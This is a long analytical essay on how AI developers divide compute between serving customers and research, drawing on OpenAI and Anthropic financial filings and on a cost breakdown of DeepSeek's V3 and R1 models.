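Long conversations also need a lot of memory. Kimi's KV cache needs about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves room for about 31 of these conversations after it loads the parameters. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes and room for about 2,900, or ten times as many per chip. When fast memory runs out, operators have to move parts of the cache to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. SemiAnalysis describes this as a growing part of serving agents efficiently.

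FLOP per second is therefore a poor measure of how well a chip serves users. Nvidia's GB300 rack does 50 percent more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 rack and has about 54 percent more memory, but it reads that memory no faster, so it speeds up prefill more than decoding. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The improvement from one chip to another can be much larger on this index than in raw FLOP per second (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

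Serving also places fewer demands on a data centre than pretraining does. One rack can hold a complete copy of a model like Kimi and handle requests independently of other racks, so a company can spread its serving across many data centres. That is much harder with a large pretraining run, because its chips have to stay synchronised.

### Moving chips between serving and training

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. In a May 2026 podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), Anthropic's finance chief said the company uses all three "fungibly" for developing models, for its own staff's work and for customers, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. This took several years and included building its own compilers, which translate programs into instructions for each kind of chip. Anthropic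 still gives each generation of chips the work that suits it best, so the chips are only partly interchangeable.

Moving chips from serving to RL is easiest. Rao called RL "basically inference within a sandbox with a reward function", and most of the chips in Beam's RL run were generating text. RL rollouts can also run at night, when fewer customers need the chips. Engineering work that makes serving cheaper also makes rollouts cheaper, which helps train the next model.

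A company can easily put the chips at a large training site to other uses, but moving chips into pretraining is harder because of its demands on the site. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a cluster with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s that xAI had built to train its Grok models. Podcast Digest's summary of the Rao interview, *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, says the capacity is for consumers and individual professionals. If so, a cluster built for training was switched to serving users without any change in the hardware.

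This makes "spending on inference" hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for inference, but OpenAI could have chosen a different split with much of the same hardware. Some inference also contributes to the next model. Rao said Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute that its employees use to run its models, but keeps it because it speeds up their work. At OpenAI, the value of researchers' coding-agent use, measured at public prices, was doubling roughly every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This use could reasonably count as either inference or model development.

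Chip purchases also don't show how much computing power will go to serving users rather than training. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026, Anthropic expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google by several gigawatts and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which together had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. These deals add serving capacity, but all of these chips can also train models.

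### Capacity, use and falling prices

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit compute therefore grew about 1.8-fold. The 4.6-fold growth was faster than the 3.4-fold a year that Epoch had estimated in May for a fixed model and request length.

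Use probably grew even faster. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processed had been growing about tenfold a year, and that an estimate of the total for all providers had been growing at a similar rate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per employee per day. Epoch estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

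The upper estimate of use is a fifth of what Epoch thinks Blackwell chips could supply with short prompts. If use grew tenfold a year and capacity grew 3.4-fold, use would reach capacity in about 18 months, or in about two years at Li's growth rate for capacity. With the longest prompts, the upper estimate of use is already eight times the available supply.

These dates are rough. Epoch's estimate covers only about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and some of that is used to train models. Token growth also includes cached text and replies from small models, so compute for serving has probably grown less than tenfold a year.

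Smaller and more efficient models are one reason prices have fallen so quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that since 2023 the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of maths, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents.

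The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate that depends on the task and on how long ago models first reached that score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold annual fall on the MATH 500 benchmark but only 3.2-fold on AIME. All of these figures are based on what customers pay, so they also reflect changes in profit margins. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr suggested that the fall would look smaller after accounting for AI companies' losses, since investors partly subsidise low prices.

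Total spending can still rise if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose a k-fold fall in price leads customers to use k^ε times as much, where ε measures how strongly they respond. Spending then changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1). If the price falls 13-fold and ε is 1.2, customers use about 22 times as much and spend 1.7 times as much. If ε is 0.8, they use about eight times as much but spend 40 percent less.

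Economists call the first case the Jevons paradox. According to Podcast Digest's summary, Rao gave the example of Anthropic's Opus model. Customers had been using the cheaper Sonnet for problems that needed Opus, so Anthropic cut the price of Opus when it released Opus 4.5, and use grew by far more than the price fell. This is weak evidence for the effect of price alone, because Opus 4.5 was also a better model. But new models are a large part of why spending grows, because many customers switch to the latest model instead of buying the old performance at a lower price, and they give it longer tasks that use more tokens.

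### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Companies order chips long before they know how many customers they will have. A business that grows 10 percent a month is about ten times larger after two years, while one that grows 15 percent is almost 29 times larger. Rao said that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, and one that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. Anthropic plans for the upper end of the range and then adjusts how it uses the chips.

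Rao said Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when this makes it harder to serve customers, but gave no figure. Teams argue for a share of the remaining compute by explaining what they would do with it, and the company can change the allocation at fairly short notice.

When a company reserves a minimum amount of computing capacity for research, customers bear more of any shortage. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic reduced usage limits at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. This fits Rao's account, although Anthropic might have needed such limits at busy times even without a minimum for research. The minimum also means that serving can grow rapidly without necessarily taking capacity from training. If demand grows more slowly than expected, the company can give researchers the chips it bought to serve customers.

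GPU rental prices also suggested a shortage in the first half of 2026. By May, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. Yet xAI could spare a whole cluster for Anthropic in the same period, so the shortage didn't affect every developer equally.

Falling chip rents or unsold servers might indicate spare capacity, but older servers could lose customers while newer racks were still full, because an H100 holds only about a tenth as many long conversations as a GB200. In the longer run, total supply could exceed demand. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, and question whether there will be enough work for them. Cloud companies that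 only rent out chips would probably notice a surplus first, because a developer such as Anthropic could use its spare capacity for RL.

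## What company accounts show about the division of spending

Company accounts support only part of the claimed shift. OpenAI and Anthropic both still spend more on developing models than on serving customers. OpenAI's spending on serving grew faster than its spending on research in 2025, while Anthropic's research spending seems to have grown faster than its serving spending in early 2026. The figures don't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether money moved from one to the other.

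### The small share of final training runs

Denain and Wu attribute about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in research compute spending in 2024, or a tenth, to final training runs. To see whether other companies divided their spending similarly, they examined two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

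| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies' listing documents give the research total. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs by converting each released model's FLOP into dollars. Companies pay for a model some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later.

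The estimates come from a simulation of 50,000 random combinations of plausible values, because the exact utilization and prices weren't known. The price of a chip-hour mostly fell between $1.50 and $3. Utilization varied too, so a pretraining run at the cheap end of both ranges costs less than a quarter as much as the same run at the expensive end. Each simulated case applied one price to all of a company's models, so an error in the price would shift all their estimated costs in the same direction.

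MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This estimate is probably too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the research total.

The research totals may also be too low. Z.ai's total covers fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of its own hardware, so its true share for final runs may be below 12.3 percent. For MiniMax, a separate breakdown by Epoch AI lists $142 million of research compute in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu count for twelve months. If that figure is right, MiniMax's share for final runs is also too high.

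None of these corrections would make final runs the majority of research spending. A company can therefore greatly change how it trains its released models with little effect on its research budget. If OpenAI had moved half of its $500 million from pretraining to RL, only 5 percent of its research compute would have changed use.

### OpenAI's research and serving costs

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified.

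| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× |

OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is what it spends to deliver the products it sells, is mainly the cost of running models for customers. OpenAI spent about $2.90 on research and development for every dollar of cost of revenue in 2024, and about $2.60 in 2025. Cost of revenue therefore grew slightly faster proportionally, but research and development spending rose by more in dollars, $11.4 billion compared with $4.9 billion.

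The research and development figures in these ratios include researchers' salaries and stock compensation, so they can rise without any increase in chip use. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, are a closer guide to compute spending. According to Zitron, Microsoft charged OpenAI $10.59 billion under research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. By this measure, OpenAI spent $1.75 on research for every dollar it spent on serving.

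Microsoft's charges made up 55 percent ($10.59 billion) of OpenAI's research and development expense and 81 percent of its cost of revenue. The other $8.6 billion of research and development expense covered staff, any other cloud suppliers and all remaining costs. Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion was most likely the cost of training models, but research and development expense would normally also include experiments and other research computing.

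The accounts as reported also don't show where OpenAI records the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. A company could treat this as a cost of revenue or as marketing, since free users may later subscribe. OpenAI's sales and marketing expense grew fivefold in 2025, which might suggest that it includes some free use. But Microsoft charged only $527 million under that heading, and counting all of it as serving would lower the ratio of research to serving in Microsoft's charges only from 1.75 to 1.6. Even if all sales and marketing expense went to serving free users, research and development would still have cost 1.4 times as much as serving in 2025.

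OpenAI's costs excluded some of the compute used to serve its models. Microsoft also sells access to these models through its own cloud, and before 2026 OpenAI received 20 percent of that revenue without paying for the chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch thinks this compute could have been up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own supply. If OpenAI divided its own compute evenly between research and serving, counting that extra quarter as serving would reduce research's share from 50 to 40 percent.

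### Anthropic's filings

Anthropic's accounts allow a more direct comparison because the company reports a separate total for compute and infrastructure. On October 26, 2026, it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a US company files before selling shares to the public. A week later it added unaudited third-quarter results.

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That puts serving at less than $3 billion. If nearly all the rest went to research, Anthropic spent at least twice as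 much on research compute as on serving.

R&D World's *Anthropic’s R&D budget now rivals Eli Lilly’s* puts Anthropic's total research and development expense at $9.74 billion for the half-year, which is more than its whole compute bill. If $6 billion of that was compute, the other $3.7 billion went to staff and other costs. Pay can account for a lot of the $3.7 billion, since Hale's (2026) *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. Comparing Anthropic's research and development expense with its serving costs would therefore exaggerate how much of its compute goes to research, as the same comparison does for OpenAI.

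The compute bill then nearly doubled in one quarter. The table combines the half-year figures with revenue and third-quarter costs from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. The figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the half-year total and Sacra's ratio of revenue to compute.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
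|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.50 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $0.68 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for compute that Anthropic rented on short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this costs significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts. The rise in spending therefore overstates the rise in computing power. If short-term compute costs twice as much and Anthropic had none of it in the second quarter, the third-quarter bill at long-term prices would have been about $7.4 billion, up 33 percent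 instead of 78 percent.

The extra capacity could have been for research, customers or both. Revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter, but that could be because short-term compute was expensive, Anthropic did more research, or it cut its prices. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic's net loss is an even worse guide to its compute spending. According to Sacra, $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter came from non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. Before those changes, Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million. Rubio-Licht (2026), however, attributes the net loss largely to computing costs in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

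### Computing power at the five largest developers

Rented chips differ in price, so spending is only a rough measure of a company's computing power. Epoch AI estimates computing power directly, as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. The shares in the last column come from Epoch's breakdowns of OpenAI's compute and Anthropic's spending.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range | Research share in 2025 |
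|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | About half of compute |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | No estimate |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | About 60% of compute spending |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | No estimate |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | No estimate |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to work out which chips OpenAI probably had, then divided the power by how much each kind of server draws. As a check, it estimated the number of chips from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill and typical rental prices. The two methods gave 1.74 million and 1.64 million chips, close enough to make the total fairly reliable.

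Anthropic's total is less certain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Since the capacity figure describes one moment and the bill covers the whole year, the gap may be due to Anthropic adding most of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic may also have paid less for the Amazon and Google chips that make up much of its supply.

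The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch doesn't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier AI, cloud customers and other products. There is even less financial evidence that these companies moved compute from training to serving than there is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Whether research or serving is growing faster

At OpenAI, serving almost certainly grew faster than research in 2025, and the gap in growth was wider for compute spending than for total expenses. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2024 was $6.8 billion, of which an estimated $5 billion was for research compute, leaving $1.8 billion for serving. In 2025, research compute cost about $8.2 billion if it was half of the $16.3 billion bill, or $10.6 billion based on Microsoft's charges, which is 1.6 to 2.1 times its 2024 level. Serving cost between $6.0 billion and $8.2 billion, or 3.4 to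 4.5 times its 2024 level.

The range is wide partly because the sources give different figures. Microsoft's charges alone came to $17.2 billion in 2025, more than the total cloud bill that Epoch uses, so they may include payments for things other than compute. The serving figure for 2024 is also uncertain because it was calculated by subtracting an estimate of research compute. If research compute cost $4.5 billion in 2024 instead of $5 billion, serving grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.5, which is still faster than research.

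Anthropic seems to have shifted its spending the other way, from serving toward research. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and kept 40 percent of its $4.5 billion revenue as gross margin. Epoch estimates that serving cost the other 60 percent, or $2.7 billion. Serving therefore made up 40 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, compared with less than a third in the first half of 2026. Spending on serving in that half-year was less than 2.2 times the 2025 half-year average. If nearly all the remaining compute spending was for research, research spending was at least 2.9 times its 2025 half-year average.

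The total for 2025 fits Anthropic's later filing, which reports $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for the first nine months. That leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, an amount between those for the quarters before and after it. The division of spending is much less certain. Epoch calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, and they assume that the whole cost of revenue was compute. If serving cost $2.2 billion in 2025 instead of $2.7 billion, with the same total, its share was already below a third and may not have changed.

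Still, Anthropic's serving costs grew far more slowly than its sales. Revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while total compute costs were 3.8 times higher. By these estimates, each dollar of serving compute brought in about $1.70 of revenue in 2025 and more than $5.40 in the first half of 2026. A company that gains customers rapidly therefore doesn't necessarily have to give them a larger share of its chips.

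MiniMax and Z.ai spent even less on inference relative to research, because they had few paying customers. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference compute in the first nine months of 2025, about a quarter of what it spent on research compute. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025 and $183 million on research.

### What research compute pays for

The growth in research spending is consistent with very different ways of training models. A $500 million training run, roughly what Epoch thinks Grok 4 cost, would be less than 5 percent of the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for research in 2025. If OpenAI had doubled such a run, cancelled it or spent the money on RL instead, its research total would have been almost the same.

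Experiments also make it hard to separate spending on pretraining from spending on RL. A company may pretrain a small model to test a new RL method, or use RL to compare two pretrained models. It might count the cost of rollouts for these tests as experiments, RL or inference, depending on its definitions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a reason why experiments might take more of the money as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

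Rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, whether by people or AI, and C is research compute. Doubling only the labour raises the rate of progress by 46 percent, because the extra researchers have to share the same chips. Doubling both doubles the rate. A company whose AI agents can test many more ideas therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration in AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the figure falls below 50 percent after accounting for the extra research compute. Tadepalli's argument explains why Anthropic would want more compute for experiments, but it doesn't show how much the company bought for them.

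In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measurements. A snapshot from 2026 can't show what changed after late 2024, but regular figures with the same definitions would show later changes.

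Growth in total spending on research and serving is the best-documented part of the shift. OpenAI's audited accounts also show cost of revenue rising faster than research and development in 2025. The split of compute alone between research and serving has to be inferred from cloud bills, press reports and supplier charges, although research clearly gets the larger share at Anthropic and likely does at OpenAI. The move from pretraining to RL is also inferred from technical reports and statements about particular models, such as Beam. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published comparable figures for their main models.

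### Spending commitments

Both companies plan to spend much more. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

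OpenAI's longer-term spending plans have also grown. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Part of the increase may be because the July figure also includes infrastructure.

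Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030 and most of the rest by 2045. Some of the money is for data centres that outside partners will set up and manage for Anthropic, a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it.

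These totals show that Anthropic expects to need far more computing power, but not whether it will use that power for training or for customers. They also cover up to two decades, so near-term payments better indicate how fast it plans to grow. Sacra puts the amount due in the 12 months after September 2026 at $69.8 billion, about 1.8 times what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

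## What open reasoning models changed for leaders and followers

OpenAI had begun to put more compute into RL and longer answers before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so R1 could have sped up the shift but can't have started it. R1 also showed companies with much smaller budgets how to build their own reasoning models.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases an early version of o1 |
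| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, and DeepSeek releases V3 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and describes how it trained the model |
| January 31, 2025 | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini |

OpenAI's o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), already reported that the model improved with more RL and more time to think, and that scaling this approach had different limits from scaling pretraining. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage", so it evidently expected rivals to try the same approach.

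OpenAI then acted on the result by training o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1. It announced o3 a month before R1 appeared in January. When OpenAI released o3 in April, it reported "an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and reasoning during use. Some of that work may have happened after R1 appeared, but OpenAI had already decided to scale up.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), reports that every major lab was publishing research on test-time compute by mid-2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on the outputs of an early R1-series model, so DeepSeek had its own reasoning model by December of that year.

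### What DeepSeek's costs include

R1 alarmed investors because it seemed to make advanced AI cheap. DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. The cost people quoted, about $6 million, was for V3, which supplied R1's base model. DeepSeek first gave a cost for R1 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

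The two technical reports give the following figures, assuming that an H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer text | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

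In September, news outlets such as CTV News reported that DeepSeek had spent $294,000 on training R1. That figure covers only the last three stages of training, about 5 percent of the total cost. A company without a strong base model would also have to pay for the other 95 percent.

The total covers only chip time, so it excludes salaries. According to the V3 report, it also excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't price its trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips, or the work of the people who checked some of the training examples. V3's post-training looks especially cheap because V3 learned reasoning from an R1-series model. The 5,000 hours can't include training that model, since R1-Zero alone took 20 times as many.

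DeepSeek also needed the chips before it could start. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, cites an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he values at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 H800s that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million, seven times the published total for both models. DeepSeek could reuse the chips, so their purchase price overstates the cost of one run. But a company without chips couldn't have repeated the work with $6 million unless it rented them.

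If the report is right, all of V3's and R1's published training would have used the 50,000 chips for only about two and a half days. At $2 an hour, 50,000 chips would cost about $880 million a year. That is less than a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so Amodei's conclusion that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies goes too far in OpenAI's case.

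Even so, DeepSeek saved a lot of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 chip-hours and performed no better than V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is 11.6 times the chip-hours of V3's pretraining. By the rule of six, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's figure for the Llama model is also 11.6 times higher. The two companies therefore got about the same number of operations from each chip-hour. DeepSeek needed fewer operations because V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion.

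Amodei argues that V3 was no cheaper than the industry's normal progress would predict. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for a few tens of millions of dollars. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, and V3's weaker performance accounts for another factor of two, Sonnet should have cost about eight times as much as V3. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it actually cost a little over five times as much.

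This conclusion depends on the fourfold rate, which Amodei calls a guess. His team's 2020 estimate was 1.68-fold a year, which excluded improvements in hardware and efficiency. At that rate, the expected ratio would be 3.4, and V3 would be ahead of the trend. Amodei also runs a competing company and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But his comparison still shows why much of the coverage was wrong to compare $6 million with the billions that American companies spend in total.

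### Whether R1 changed what the leading companies did

R1 gave researchers a full recipe and a working model to study, whereas OpenAI had published only results. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all of that year's work on RL for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

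The leading companies had less use for the recipe. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) explains that GRPO, the RL method behind R1, became popular among open-source developers because it needs less memory. Patel and AJ expected the large labs to keep using versions of PPO, an older method that OpenAI invented and had since improved privately.

R1 could also have influenced the leaders through competition. On January 28, OpenAI's Sam Altman called R1 impressive for its price and promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini three days later. It had already announced o3, so R1 could have changed the release date but hardly the decision to build the model. In the same message, quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025), Altman said OpenAI would mostly keep to its existing research plans and that compute mattered more than ever. He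 had an obvious reason to reassure investors, but OpenAI's later spending fits what he said.

R1's effect on prices is harder to judge because they were already falling fast. Amodei notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost customers about a tenth as much as the original GPT-4 had 15 months earlier, and did better on nearly every benchmark. Open-weight models clearly compete on price now. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, launched in October 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But OpenAI, a closed company, was already selling GPT-6.1 Sol at the same price as Kimi, though competition from open models may be part of the reason.

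The leaders had enough reasons apart from R1 to move compute into RL. RL brought larger gains per dollar than pretraining, GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. R1 also didn't lead to an immediate change in budgets that outsiders could detect. In June 2025, five months after its release, Patel and AJ still described the labs' spending on RL as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

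R1 probably brought some releases forward, and it may have helped executives argue for RL inside their companies. Only internal budgets from early 2025 could show how much effect it had. Public evidence suggests that R1 had a small effect on the leaders' shift in spending and a much larger effect on what other developers could do.

### Amodei's argument that savings pay for stronger models

Many investors reasoned that if training became cheaper, AI companies would need fewer chips. Amodei argued the opposite. He used an invented example in which a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. This can be written as a formula, where B is the budget in millions of dollars and m is how much further an innovation makes each dollar go:

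Percentage solved = 20 + 20 × log10(m × B)

If an innovation raises m from 1 to 2, a company with a $100 million budget can train a model that solves 60 percent of the tasks and save $50 million, or spend the full budget on one that solves 66 percent. Amodei says companies choose the better model because greater intelligence is so valuable. He expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's improvements and still spend billions on training.

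The example supports only part of this claim. Raising the budget from $50 million to $100 million adds 6 percentage points both before and after the innovation. If each point is worth the same, the best budget hasn't changed, so the company has no reason to cut or raise its spending. Amodei says that such innovations typically lead companies to spend more. This could happen if later points are worth more than earlier ones, as when a model that can finish a whole job is worth far more than one that can do most of it. It could also happen if better models attract more investment.

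In January 2025, every company still spent little on reinforcement learning (RL). Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point", at which several companies could produce good reasoning models if they had a strong base model. He expected RL spending to rise into the billions, which would leave fewer companies able to keep up.

OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from $5 billion in 2024 to between $8 billion and $11 billion in 2025, even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell about 13-fold a year. Its final training run probably shrank for GPT-5, but grew again for GPT-6 Astra.

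His forecast for RL seems to have partly come true. If xAI's chart for Grok 4 means that RL accounted for half of the roughly $500 million training cost, xAI spent about $250 million on it. No company has published a figure in the billions, although the largest ones could have spent that much by now. The prediction that fewer companies would keep up has been less accurate.

### How followers keep up

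A company behind the frontier can save money by learning what others have already tried. Denain and Wu point out that leaders have to test many research directions, while followers can read papers, hear rumours, study a rival's model or simply know that something is possible. If a leader spent $5 billion on research compute, including $500 million on final training runs, a follower that could skip every experiment would need only the $500 million.

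No real company can skip them all. If followers did save much this way, final runs should make up a larger share of their research spending. That was true of MiniMax but not clearly of Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion.

Distillation is a more direct shortcut. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by a version of R1 still in training. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, and each model trained on them two or three times. By the rule of six, three passes with the largest model, at 70 billion parameters, would take about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At 25 percent utilization, that is roughly 6,000 H800-hours, or $12,000. The smaller models gained much of the benefit of RL at a tiny fraction of its cost, but only because DeepSeek had already trained R1.

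Followers can also distill closed models, usually against the owners' wishes. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic said MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. In January 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text.

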